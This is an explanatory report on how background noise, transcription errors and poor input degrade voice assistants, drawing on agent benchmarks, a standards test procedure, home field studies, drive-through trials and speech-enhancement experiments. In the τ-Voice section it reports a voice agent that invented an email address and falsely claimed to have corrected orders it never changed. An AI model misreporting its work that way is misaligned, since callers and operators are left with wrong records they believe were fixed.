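Almost one request in five fails, although no stage fails more than 8% of the time.

In a noisy kitchen, failures at different stages are connected, because the same fan can drown out the wake word, the end of the sentence and the words in between. If all the failures fall within the same 8% of requests, the assistant completes 92%, the success rate of its weakest stage. If no request fails at more than one stage, the failures add up to 3 + 4 + 8 + 5 = 20%, and the assistant completes 80%. With only the four failure rates, we can therefore tell only that the assistant completes between 80% and 92% of requests.

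It is a bigger problem when the four rates come from tests in quiet rooms. If the fan doubles the failure rate of every stage, the product becomes 0.94 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.90 ≈ 0.65, so about a third of requests fail when a person cooks with the fan on.

The multiplication is exact only if developers measure each stage in the same noise and on the requests that the previous stages handled correctly. It also assumes that later stages never repair earlier errors, but language models often repair them, for example when a transcript has "kitchen lite" instead of "kitchen light".

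### From wrong words to failed tasks

The word error rate (WER) is a poor guide to whether a particular task will succeed. In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned written instructions for a computer-operating agent into speech. They gave the same agent ten versions of each of 50 command-line tasks, eight transcribed from synthetic speech and two in writing. The correlation between transcription accuracy and task success was 0.22 (1 would be perfect). Task success correlated more strongly, at 0.47, with a measure of whether the transcript kept the details that count in grading the task, such as file names and limits.

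The correlation is weak partly because the agent often failed even with perfect input. Its average score on the full set of 60 tasks was 40.8% with the original written instructions. When Chiba and colleagues averaged each input version's results over all the tasks, the correlation with transcription accuracy rose to 0.51. WER is therefore more useful for comparing recognisers than for predicting the outcome of one request, although ten versions are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

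The agent scored 24.2% with transcripts from the recogniser Parakeet and 40.8% with transcripts from Gemini, which matched its score with the written instructions. No noise was added, so Parakeet's result shows that transcription alone can reduce an agent's score. The instructions were unusually hard to transcribe, though, because they were long and full of file paths that few people would read aloud.

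In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted 313 written requests to synthetic speech and compared the tool calls that voice models made from each version to see which details went wrong. The three models they examined most closely were 1.8 to 4.8 points less accurate with speech.

The researchers then sorted the cases in which a model made the right tool call from text but not from speech. The model chose the right tool and fields but entered a wrong or incomplete value in 57% of these cases for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. In another 26 to 37% of cases, depending on the model, it got the basic decision about using a tool wrong.

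Speech probably did not cause all of these failures. Gemini's 229 cases make up 12% of its speech trials, but its overall accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, so it must have done better with speech than with text in many other trials. This suggests that part of the difference was ordinary variation between runs.

### τ-Voice: simulated calls to customer service

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on complete telephone conversations. The benchmark has 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telecoms company. An agent must identify the caller, follow the company's rules and change records in a database, for instance to exchange an item or move a flight. It passes only if the database is correct at the end and it has given the caller the information the task requires.

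A language model, GPT-4.1, plays the caller. In one scenario, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle for an easier one and correct a mistyped address, but cannot remember the email address on the account. The caller gives little information at first and adds details when the agent asks. A speech synthesiser reads the caller's lines aloud, and software then adds noise and telephone effects. The two sides exchange audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, so both can talk at once. Because the caller receives the agent's words as text, it cannot mishear them.

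Each agent took the calls under two sets of conditions.

| | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Two American speakers | Five speakers, most with strong accents |
| Background noise | None | Voices, television news or traffic, at an SNR of about 15 dB |
| Sudden noise | None | About once a minute, such as a dog or a car horn, at −5 to +10 dB |
| Telephone line | Landline coding | Landline coding, dropouts and muffled speech |
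| Turn-taking | No interruptions | Interruptions, "mm-hmm", coughs and remarks to other people |

The next table shows the share of tasks each system completed on the first attempt. For the voice agents, the first figure is for clean conditions and the second is for realistic ones. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did the same tasks in text.

| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google, voice | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice |
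|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 81% | 76% | 45% / 30% | 71% / 45% | 48% / 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 28% / 30% | 48% / 40% | 46% / 36% |
| Telecoms | 90% | 34% | 20% / 18% | 28% / 21% | 58% / 40% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 31% / 26% | 49% / 35% | 51% / 38% |

The best voice agent on average, from xAI, completed 51% of tasks in clean conditions and 38% in realistic ones. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. About three quarters of the gap between 85% and 38% was present before the researchers added any noise.

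Much of the first drop probably comes from differences between the models rather than from the sound. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, while a voice agent has to reply within a second or two. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length first, completed 54% of the tasks in writing, only 3 points more than xAI's agent on the telephone. However, the clean calls had landline coding, so poor sound may account for a small part of the first drop.

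#### How much of the second drop came from noise

The realistic calls differed from the clean ones in accents, turn-taking and noise, which here includes dropouts and muffled speech. To separate these effects, Ray and colleagues repeated the shop tasks with one group of changes at a time.

| Shop tasks | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
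| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Noise alone lowered the results by 2 to 4 percentage points, or at most about five of the 114 tasks, which could be chance. OpenAI's result in clean conditions was 71% here but 67.5% over two runs, a difference nearly as large as the apparent effect of noise. The full drop from clean to realistic conditions, however, was statistically significant for all three agents.

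The test represents a caller in a fairly quiet place with occasional loud interruptions. Its background SNR of 15 dB falls within the range that Saini and colleagues class as comfortable, whereas Miles and colleagues measured 0.4 dB in a living room with the television on. Saini and colleagues found far larger losses in recognition at lower ratios. The benchmark does not measure how those losses would affect the tasks, so its figures do not show that noise hardly matters to voice agents.

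#### What went wrong in the calls

Two people examined 91 failed calls and identified the first critical error in each. They chose 43 calls from tasks that text models could do but most voice agents failed even in clean conditions. The other 48 came from tasks that most voice agents completed in clean conditions but not in realistic ones.

| First critical error | Failed in clean conditions | Failed only in realistic conditions |
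|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning or execution | 13 | 16 |
| Agent's transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent did not respond, or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller's mistake | 9 | 5 |

Transcription errors accounted for a third of the failures in the second group, compared with 23% in the first. They most often occurred while the agent was identifying the caller. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them letter by letter. Without the right account, they could not do anything else.

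In the jigsaw call, the agent looked up an email address that the caller had never given. It later found the account by name and postcode, but made only one of the four required changes, correcting the address in the customer's profile. It falsely claimed to have corrected the orders too, and never exchanged the puzzle. Transcription accuracy would not have revealed these failures.

The agents also spoke or stayed silent at the wrong times. In realistic conditions, OpenAI's agent reacted wrongly to 95% of coughs and similar sounds, either by stopping mid-sentence or by answering them. Google's agent left 19% of the caller's turns unanswered, up from 4% in clean conditions. xAI's agent did best on the tasks on average, but it interrupted the caller 84 times per 100 turns, compared with 44 in clean conditions.

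All the callers had synthetic voices and spoke English, and they were more patient than real customers. The agents date from December 2025 to February 2026, so newer ones may do better.

### Working out whether noise caused a failure

Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, argue that an agent can make errors in a noisy test for reasons other than the noise. For example, an agent that fails 40% of tasks in noise might fail 38% of the same tasks in silence. Testers therefore need to compare matched clean and degraded recordings, as researchers do for recognisers, but measure completed tasks.

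Laskar and colleagues added recorded noise from places such as cafés, kitchens and buses, at signal-to-noise ratios of 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB. Qwen3-Omni, the only model they tested this way, became only modestly less accurate as the noise increased. But the noise did little to obscure the words. For the clearest of the three synthetic voices, Whisper's word error rate was 3.4% without noise, 4.2% at 20 dB and 4.3% at 5 dB. The test therefore cannot show what happens to tool calls when a recogniser gets half the words wrong.

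VoiceBench, from 2024, is one of two broader benchmarks that also include poor sound. Ivry and colleagues describe it as a test of how spoken requests and listening conditions affect the quality of an assistant's answers. It does not check whether the assistant carries out the right action.

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tests recognisers separately on speech with background music and speech with noise such as traffic or restaurant chatter. This helps to show which type of sound causes trouble. For assistants that reply in speech, listeners rate how useful and stable the replies remain when the user's audio is degraded. The benchmark groups this test with tests of hostile and urgent users, so the combined score does not isolate the effect of sound quality. The ratings also do not measure whether the assistant completed a task correctly, such as sending a parcel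 to the right address.

#### The TRACE procedure

Ivry and colleagues propose a procedure, TRACE, for testing an assistant on its own tasks. In their example, a user says "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street". If the assistant mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty" and places the order at once, the package goes to the wrong house.

Mishearing is only one way for this request to go wrong. An assistant may hear both numbers correctly but mistake a bystander's "fifty" for the user's correction. Or the user may say "fifty, sorry, fifteen", and noise may hide the start of the correction, so the assistant orders too soon. A test of the recogniser alone would miss the bystander error and might miss the early order.

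TRACE has five steps:

- Task: define the goal and the forbidden actions. Here the goal is exactly one order to number 15, and the assistant must not guess the number or place a wrong order, even if it later cancels it.
- Recording: choose a recording of the request and mark where the important word begins and ends.
- Acoustics: make a degraded copy and check what information it still contains. In the example, silence replaces "fifteen".
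- Comparison: run the same assistant on both versions, each time in a new conversation, with the same rules for how the user replies to questions.
- Effects: count successes, forbidden actions, recoveries and extra turns for the user.

The third step replaces the number with silence, which makes the correct behaviour clear. With no other clue available, the assistant can succeed only by getting the number from the user. If the step added noise instead, the number might still be audible, and an assistant that acted at once could be right.

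The table shows invented results for ten recordings, which Ivry and colleagues use to explain the scoring.

| Hypothetical result | Original recording | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order in place at the end | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Assistant did something forbidden | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Success: correct order, nothing forbidden | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average extra turns for the user | 0.1 | 0.8 |

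In two of the conversations with the number removed, the assistant guessed "fifteen" and was right. An ordinary test of the final outcome would count these as successes, but TRACE counts them as failures because the next guess could be wrong. Similarly, the one failure with the original recording was a wrong order, which the assistant cancelled and replaced after the user objected.

Nobody has yet shown that TRACE predicts how assistants perform in real use, and Ivry and colleagues present no experiment. Real tests would need far more than ten recordings, since a fall from nine successes to six could easily be due to chance. The example also makes recovery look easier than it is, because it leaves the user's replies free of noise. In a real kitchen, the same fan would still be running when the user repeated a number.

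### When context repairs the errors

A very inaccurate transcript can still be good enough for some purposes. Cornell and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash transcripts of office meetings produced by entrants in the CHiME-8 competitions, and asked for summaries of about 200 words. Summaries based on transcripts with error rates above 50% were roughly as good as those based on the best transcripts, which had error rates of about 11%. Most of the differences in score were within the margin of error.

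The result is less surprising because these error rates also count words credited to the wrong speaker as errors, so a transcript with a 50% error rate may contain far more than half the words. The type of error mattered more than the rate. Transcripts from which Cornell and colleagues had randomly deleted half the words had a similar error rate but produced clearly worse summaries.

The scoring may also have missed some of the damage. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the summaries, and two other automatic methods gave similar results. Randomly reassigning speaker labels did not lower the ratings by a comparable amount, although a summary that credits a decision to the wrong person could cause trouble in an office. Meetings with more transcription errors still tended to get lower ratings from GPT-4o, with a correlation of −0.51.

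Summaries can stay accurate despite many recognition errors because people repeat themselves. The meetings lasted about six minutes and contained around 1,600 words on a set topic. If a recogniser loses half of all words at random and the participants say "budget" five times, the chance that it catches the word at least once is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, compared with 50% for a detail mentioned only once. The surrounding sentences also help a language model guess missing words and ignore words that don't fit.

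A short command has little of this repetition. In "Turn off the kitchen light at ten", the user says "off" and "ten" only once, and the sentence would make just as much sense with "on" or "two". A language model can repair the command's grammar, but it cannot determine from the words alone which time the user wanted.

Names and numbers are harder still, because every character matters and the rest of the sentence rarely helps. If a recogniser gets each digit right 98% of the time, it gets all eight digits of an order number right 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time. At the same accuracy per character, it gets a 20-character email address right 67% of the time. This helps explain why callers in the study by Ray and colleagues often could not get past the identity check.

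Information from outside the conversation can help an assistant detect or correct misheard words. If a misheard email address matches no account, the assistant can detect that something is wrong. Chiba and colleagues had a language model correct technical terms in transcripts using material from the user's own workspace. On 15 tasks they had chosen in advance because the workspace contained many relevant terms, this raised the agent's score with Parakeet from 40.6% to 52.5%. Over all 50 tasks, the score stayed at 22.7%. A list of files helps if the user names one, but it cannot show whether a new delivery should go to number 15 or number 50.

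### Testing a smart speaker in a laboratory living room

The tests described so far feed audio files or streams directly into software, so they leave out the effects of a real device's microphones, its case and the wall behind it. *Methods and procedures for evaluating performance of voice-controlled devices and functions* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, describes how to test the finished product. It covers "far talk" devices, which people use from more than two metres away.

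#### The room and the voice

The main test room imitates an open-plan kitchen and living room with a volume of 70 to 90 cubic metres. Technicians adjust the reverberation by moving rugs and opening or closing curtains. Sound takes about 0.3 seconds to fall by 60 dB in one setting and 0.45 to 0.5 seconds in another.

A smart speaker stands in turn against a wall on an entertainment unit, on a kitchen counter where a cabinet partly blocks the sound, and on a table in the middle of the room. The voice comes from the couch, the sink or a corner, at distances from 1.3 to 5.2 metres. In some positions, the talker faces away from the device.

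Testers usually play recorded commands through an artificial head and torso with a loudspeaker in its mouth, because people cannot repeat commands hundreds of times in the same way. Its sound spreads around the room more like a person's voice than an ordinary loudspeaker's does. The recordings should come from at least ten people, with a balance of male and female voices.

The standard also raises the speech level in noise to imitate the way people speak up. The increase is 0.3 dB for each decibel of noise above 50 dB, up to 8 dB. Noise of 60 dB at the talker's position therefore makes the speech 3 dB louder. This rise is smaller than in the human measurements described earlier, so the test is somewhat harder for the device. ETSI recommends recording the talkers while they hear the noise through headphones, so that the recordings also capture changes in pronunciation.

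#### The noises

In the more reverberant setting, the device has to work with each of these sounds and then with all three together:

| Sound | Level at the device |
|---|---|
| Running water in the sink | 59 dB |
| Refrigerator fan | 39 dB |
| Another person talking | 60 dB |

The device also has to pick up commands over its own playback. Testers play music and steady noise through a smart speaker at two volumes, 57 and 67 dB at the talker's position.

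ETSI describes these home conditions as rather moderate and offers a harsher set that laboratories reproduce with loudspeakers. The harsher set includes a bathroom with a shower and hairdryer at 72.5 dB and a kitchen with an extractor hood, frying and a mixer at 67.3 dB. For assistants built into cars, testers put the artificial head in the driver's seat and play driving noise for at least two speeds.

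#### The measures

Testers measure how often the device misses its wake word, how many tasks it completes and how long the user waits for a response. They also play 24 hours of speech, such as talk radio, and count how often the device wakes by mistake. They can calculate WER only if the manufacturer gives them access to the transcripts.

Each attempt at a task receives a score:

| Score | Result |
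|---|---|
| +2 | Completed without extra commands |
| +1 | Completed after one or more extra commands |
| 0 | Not understood and not completed |
| −1 | Misunderstood, but the user could cancel |
| −2 | Misunderstood, and the device carried out a wrong task that the user could not cancel |

The negative scores distinguish a device that does the wrong thing from one that does nothing, which WER and a simple completion rate do not. Averaging can hide this difference, because a device that always scores 0 has the same average as one that scores +2 half the time and −2 the other half. ETSI therefore advises laboratories to publish the full distribution of scores.

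Small samples can make the results unreliable. With 600 trials, the margin of error is less than 4 percentage points. With 50 trials and a measured completion rate of 70%, the true rate could be as low as 52% at a 99% confidence level. The standard's example plan uses only 20 commands per condition so that the whole test takes about three hours, but the standard cautions that 20 commands are too few to compare one condition with another.

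The standard sets no pass marks, so a manufacturer can comply fully even if its device fails most of its tasks. The standard's example plan includes a third reverberation setting that its table of room settings does not define. Two laboratories could therefore test the same speaker in different rooms for that setting and get different results.

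## Evidence from systems in everyday use

ETSI's test room contains only the noises that the testers chose, whereas a device in a home or restaurant has to work with whatever noise occurs there. Evidence from everyday use can show that assistants fail and how those failures affect people. It rarely shows how many of the failures noise caused, because nobody has a noise-free recording of the same request for comparison.

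Such evidence is also scarce, partly because companies hold the recordings. Customers can often get only their own, and sometimes not even those. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) requested their interaction histories from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and found that only Apple gave users no access to the audio. Recordings of real requests also have no reference transcript, so somebody has to listen to them and write down what the user said. Many companies paused this work after press reports about it caused an uproar in the summer of 2019.

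Users who give up on a device can distort the figures further. Suppose 100 people make the same number of requests each day. Half the requests fail for the 20 who live in noisy homes, and 5% fail for the other 80, so the overall failure rate is 14%. If the 20 stop using it, the rate falls to 5%, even though the device has not improved.

### A month of recordings from 15 homes

For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), Mahmood, Wang and Huang built a recorder because Alexa's logs leave out much of what goes wrong. They placed it beside an Echo Dot speaker in the homes of 19 people aged 66 to 94. It started recording when Alexa's light came on and stopped ten seconds after the light went off, so it also captured how people reacted to mistakes.

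The participants made 2,552 requests in four weeks, and 632 of them (24.8%) went wrong.

| What went wrong | Failures | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa captured the words correctly but did not do what the user wanted | 406 | 15.9% |
| Alexa missed, cut off or misheard the request, or woke by mistake | 154 | 6.0% |
| The user said the wrong wake word or did not finish the request | 72 | 2.8% |

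Most of these failures would have happened in a silent room. For example, 69 of the 88 failed requests involving reminders were attempts to stop a ringing reminder, often with a phrase such as "Thank you" or "I got it". Alexa required a command such as "Stop". Newer assistants may handle such phrases better.

Misheard words could still disrupt a conversation. One man asked about Joe Biden's family, but Alexa transcribed this as "virus family" and began describing the Mayaro virus, so he had to ask again.

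Mahmood and colleagues classified the 154 speech errors by what Alexa did, so the total is not a count of failures due to noise. A television, a long pause or an indistinct voice could each make Alexa capture only part of a request. The researchers include speech difficulties and cognitive decline among the causes. The count may also be too low, because the recorder started when Alexa's light came on. If Alexa missed its wake word, the recorder captured the request only if it was still running from an earlier one.

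The recordings contain 346 separate problems, counting repeated attempts at the same request as one problem, and 186 of them were never solved. In 108 cases, the person gave up without trying again.

### Speakers that wake by mistake

Unintended activations are easier to study than missed requests because researchers can play hours of speech without the wake word and treat any activation as a mistake.

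Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television from 12 series, including *The Office* and *Narcos*, to seven smart speakers at roughly conversational volume. A camera detected when each speaker lit up, and the researchers checked the subtitles for the wake word. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain.

The study's most prominent figure, 0.95 unintended activations an hour, comes from the worst combination of device and series, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Over all 134 hours of the American test, that device had 53 different unintended activations. The Invoke speaker, which runs Microsoft's Cortana, had 54, and Apple's HomePod had 51. These totals combine both playings, so in either one, each device woke by mistake at most about once every two and a half hours.

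Most unintended activations were brief, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to record part of a private conversation.

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber with 13 days of television series, news and speech recordings. They played each recording twice and replayed every suspected trigger ten times. Two people then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a closely related word. The table gives the results for the English wake words.

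| Wake word | Confirmed triggers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 99 | "a lesson" |
| Computer | 77 | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 57 | a ringing telephone |
| Echo | 43 | "Eddard" |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 16 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 8 | "a city" |

The HomePod, which responds to "Hey Siri", was among the worst devices in one study and the best in the other. This may be partly because many triggers do not work every time. In Dubois and colleagues' study, most triggers woke the device in fewer than a quarter of the playings. Schönherr and colleagues discarded any trigger that did not work again in ten replays. The two teams also played different material. Both ran their tests in about 2019 and 2020, so neither set of rates describes current speakers.

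#### The role of noise

Noise on its own seldom woke the devices. Schönherr and colleagues played about six hours of environmental noise without speech or music, and no speaker responded. The same length of their other recordings would, on average, have produced about ten triggers across the seven wake words in the table. The only sounds other than speech that woke a speaker were the telephone and a car horn, both in television series. A television is therefore much more likely than an extractor fan to wake a smart speaker.

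Noise may still contribute by making speech less clear. Dubois and colleagues found unintended activations during Spanish dialogue, singing, quiet voices and heavy accents. Often the words did not resemble the wake word, and the researchers could not wake the device by saying the same lines themselves. They concluded that the voice, the background sound and the room's acoustics all contribute, but they did not vary these separately.

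### The trade-off between missed and false wake-ups

A wake-word detector scores each stretch of sound for how closely it resembles the wake word, and the device wakes if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false wake-ups but causes more missed ones. Because the device listens all day, even a tiny error rate matters. At one decision a second, it makes 86,400 decisions a day, so one false wake-up in every 10,000 decisions would cause almost nine a day.

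Noise makes it harder to choose a threshold because it can lower the score of a genuine wake word. Schönherr and colleagues examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo and found that it normally woke at scores above 0.57. When the device was playing music or handling a call, the threshold fell to 0.43. An "Alexa" that scored 0.50 would wake the device during music but not in silence. The lower threshold helps a user speaking over music, but a phrase such as "a lesson" would also wake the device if it scored 0.50.

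Makers can soften the trade-off by checking the wake word a second time, and all the major makers in the study did this with a more powerful recogniser on their own servers. The second check stopped all but 8 of Cortana's 197 false triggers, while about half of those for some other wake words passed both checks. It protects privacy only in part, because an Echo had already sent at least one or two seconds of sound to Amazon by the time the server rejected the trigger.

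A strict check can also reject requests from people who want to use the device. In the homes that Mahmood and colleagues studied, users said "Alexis" instead of "Alexa" 49 times. The sound was close enough to turn on the device's light, but the system then marked the request as not intended for Alexa.

#### How poor sound makes filtering harder

In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) measured the trade-off on 3,667 recorded interactions with a commercial assistant. Human labellers judged 2,358 to be real requests and 1,309 to be false wake-ups. The researchers used a language model to estimate from the transcript, the sound and the circumstances whether the user had meant to wake the assistant. The system rejected an interaction if the model's confidence that it was unintentional reached a threshold.

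| Confidence needed to reject | Clean requests wrongly rejected | Degraded requests wrongly rejected | False wake-ups stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.0% | 21.0% | 55.3% |
| 0.90 | 3.0% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the filter stopped more than half of the false wake-ups, but it also rejected about a fifth of the degraded requests, compared with 6% of the clean ones. A setting that works well in a quiet home could therefore make an assistant frustrating in a noisy one. However, only 100 requests were clean, and the degraded group included unclear pronunciation and cut-off recordings as well as noise and background speech.

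The collection is also a rare record of the sound an assistant receives in use. Only 4% of the real requests had no labelled problem, and about two thirds had background noise that changed over time. The researchers do not explain how they selected the recordings, so these shares may not be typical of all requests.

Saraswat and colleagues then provided the model with descriptions of its past mistakes. At a threshold of 0.90, the share of degraded requests it wrongly rejected fell from 10.9% to 6.5%, and the share of false wake-ups it stopped rose from 25.4% to 40.7%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the test included some of the mistakes used to write the descriptions.

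In a product, the system would infer its mistakes from what users do next. For example, a user who says "stop" probably woke the assistant by accident, while one who repeats a command probably meant to use it. These reactions could partly make up for the lack of reference transcripts, but silence is ambiguous because, as Saraswat and colleagues note, the user may be satisfied or may have lost interest.

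### Drive-through ordering

A drive-through ordering system has to recognise speech outdoors, often from someone in a car with the engine running. McDonald's began testing one at ten Chicago restaurants in 2021. NBC Chicago reported that its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said about 85% of orders were accurate and staff had to take about a fifth of orders. If the 85% covers only the orders that the system took, the system completed about 68% of all orders correctly without help. The following year, Restaurant Dive described an analysts' report that put accuracy at 24 Illinois restaurants in the low 80s, while McDonald's wanted at least 95% before expanding.

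In June 2024, McDonald's ended a test of AI drive-thru ordering with IBM that had reached more than 100 restaurants. Fortune (2024) described videos of customers receiving things they had not ordered, including nine sweet teas and two pats of butter. People share such videos because they are funny, so the videos show that bad errors happened but not how often. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* adds that the system sometimes picked up orders from nearby cars, and that McDonald's declined to comment on the system's accuracy.

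The people quoted in these reports gave reasons other than engine and wind noise for the system's difficulties. Kempczinski told investors in 2021 that it had to cope with endless variations in promotions, menus, dialects and weather, according to Restaurant Dive. Unnamed sources cited by ABC News mentioned accents and dialects "among other challenges". Weather could include wind and rain noise, and an order from the next car is a clear case of a competing talker. But none of this shows what share of the wrong orders came from poor sound. The accuracy figures lack a comparison with staff taking orders at the same restaurants.

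The end of the trial is weak evidence too. McDonald's said its work with IBM had given it confidence that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future. Just over a month after that announcement, Fortune (2024) reported that Taco Bell was expanding its own AI ordering, while its owner, Yum! Brands, was testing the technology at five KFC restaurants in Australia. Yum! said the system would free workers for other tasks, but that does not show how accurately it took orders. Both chains take orders amid noise from cars and weather, so noise alone probably does not explain their opposite decisions.

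### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Poor input also affects deployed systems that work with images. Google developed a system that examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. They found that social and physical conditions at the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work.

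Beede and colleagues report that nurses assessed each photograph before an eye specialist reviewed it, and that their ability to do this varied. The clinics therefore had good reason to want help. But Google acknowledges in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that an algorithm can also unintentionally hinder diagnosis.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a separate trial in Thailand, in which an AI system assessed 7,651 patients and specialists checked every image as a precaution. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for further care because of retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight, or a photograph that could not be graded. Someone with healthy eyes could therefore need another appointment because a photograph was unclear.

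The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, but that figure does not show how many people had to return because of a poor photograph. The overall referral rate does not show this either, because it combines referrals made for every reason. To measure the burden of poor input, a clinic would have to count the referrals caused by poor photographs separately and record how many of those patients turned out to be healthy.

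### What makers tell their customers

Product guidance is also evidence, since a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. Microsoft's *Improve speech recognition with Voice access* explains how to control a computer by voice when other people are talking. The Voice Isolation feature learns the user's voice from a short reading and then filters out other sounds. Microsoft advises people to record the reading in a quiet place without echo, but only the setup requires this, because the feature is meant for noisy places such as shared offices.

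Microsoft still warns that recognition errors may occur "in very noisy environments". The feature works best when other people are quieter than the user. It may let through the speech of someone who talks at the same time, and it has more trouble with voices that resemble the user's. These limits match the difficulty with overlapping talkers in the CHiME recordings. Microsoft gives no error rates or noise levels, so a customer cannot tell whether a particular office is too loud.

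Press articles often give advice on where to put the device. Engadget's *Why your smart speaker keeps misunderstanding you (and how to fix it)* recommends keeping a smart speaker away from fans and surround-sound speakers, and at least a foot from walls. This fits what experiments show about noise and reflections, but the article does not report a test of how much moving the speaker helps.

In September 2026, Google updated its home assistant, Gemini for Home, to better separate the user's voice from background conversations, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid. The update suggests that Google considered the problem worth fixing. The assistant should now ignore fewer requests and respond less often to talk that was not meant for it. If it does both, the update improves the trade-off between missed and false responses rather than just changing how readily the assistant responds.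 TecnoAndroid gives no figures from before or after the update, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

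## Trials of cleaning the sound before recognition

Researchers have often tested speech enhancement, which tries to separate the user's voice from other sounds, as Microsoft's Voice Isolation does. With a single microphone, enhancement often makes a recording sound cleaner but causes a modern recogniser to make more errors. The data processing inequality implies that cleaning cannot add information about the words, so it can help only by making the information already in the recording easier for the recogniser to use.

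### How single-microphone enhancement works

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, describe the four steps of MetricGAN+, a widely used enhancer:

1. Software splits the sound into short frames and calculates the strength of each frequency in each frame. The result is a grid of cells, each with a magnitude and a phase (the position of the wave in its cycle).
2. A neural network estimates a mask, which is a number for each cell. The number is near 1 where speech seems to dominate and near 0 where noise does.
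3. The software multiplies each magnitude by its mask value.
4. It combines the new magnitudes with the old phases and turns the grid back into a sound wave.

With frames of 32 milliseconds that start every 16 milliseconds, the network has to estimate about 16,000 mask values for each second of sound.

A mask value applies to everything in its cell. If a cell contains a faint "f" under louder fan noise, a value of 0.1 reduces both to a tenth, so the "f" is as weak as before compared with the fan. A value of 0 deletes the consonant along with the noise. Errors in the mask and the phases kept from the noisy recording also create artefacts, sounds that neither the talker nor the fan produced.

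Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad Are Artifacts?*, measured which kind of error does more harm. They split the enhanced signal into three parts:

enhanced signal = speech + leftover noise + artefacts

The artefacts are the errors that no combination of the original speech and noise signals can reproduce. The researchers then varied the strength of the artefacts and the leftover noise separately in simulated recordings with an SNR of 0 dB. Weakening the artefacts greatly reduced WER, while changing the leftover noise had much less effect. This is probably because recognisers are trained on plenty of ordinary noise but few artefacts.

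### Forty comparisons on medical recordings

Chondhekar and colleagues work for EkaCare, an Indian company that sells medical transcription software. Computers often suppress noise before an application receives the sound, and the researchers wanted to know whether this helps recognition.

The study used 500 recordings of mock consultations between employees. It made nine noisy versions of each by adding hospital background noise at an SNR of 10, 30 or 50 dB, short sounds such as beeps and slamming doors at the same three SNRs, or white noise at three volumes. Four recognisers transcribed the original and noisy recordings, with and without MetricGAN+. The study scored the transcripts with a form of WER that ignores differences in notation, such as "5mg" for "five milligrams".

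Enhancement raised the error rate in all 40 comparisons, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The table shows the rates without and with enhancement in the loudest noise of each type.

| Recogniser | Hospital noise, 10 dB | Short sounds, 10 dB | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large-v3 | 8.8% → 25.8% | 8.0% → 17.7% | 16.2% → 51.1% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% → 16.8% | 10.1% → 13.3% | 15.6% → 27.5% |
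| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3% → 12.3% | 6.4% → 9.5% | 11.2% → 57.8% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% → 9.2% | 3.5% → 6.9% | 7.7% → 22.5% |

The largest losses came from white noise, which is rare in homes and clinics. The median increase over all 40 comparisons was 3.3 points. Half the comparisons used either the original recordings or recordings with noise at least 1,000 times weaker than the speech. These gave an enhancer almost nothing to remove, so it could do little except make recognition worse.

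All 40 comparisons used the same enhancer and the same 500 conversations, so the result is less general than it looks. The enhancer, MetricGAN+, was trained to raise automatic scores for how speech sounds to people, and its training did not reward correct transcripts. The noise was artificial and lacked the echo of a real clinic. EkaCare has a commercial interest in Parrotlet-a, its own product, which is a reason for caution about that recogniser's first place. That interest has less bearing on whether enhancement helped, because all four recognisers got worse with it.

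### Better-sounding speech can be harder to understand

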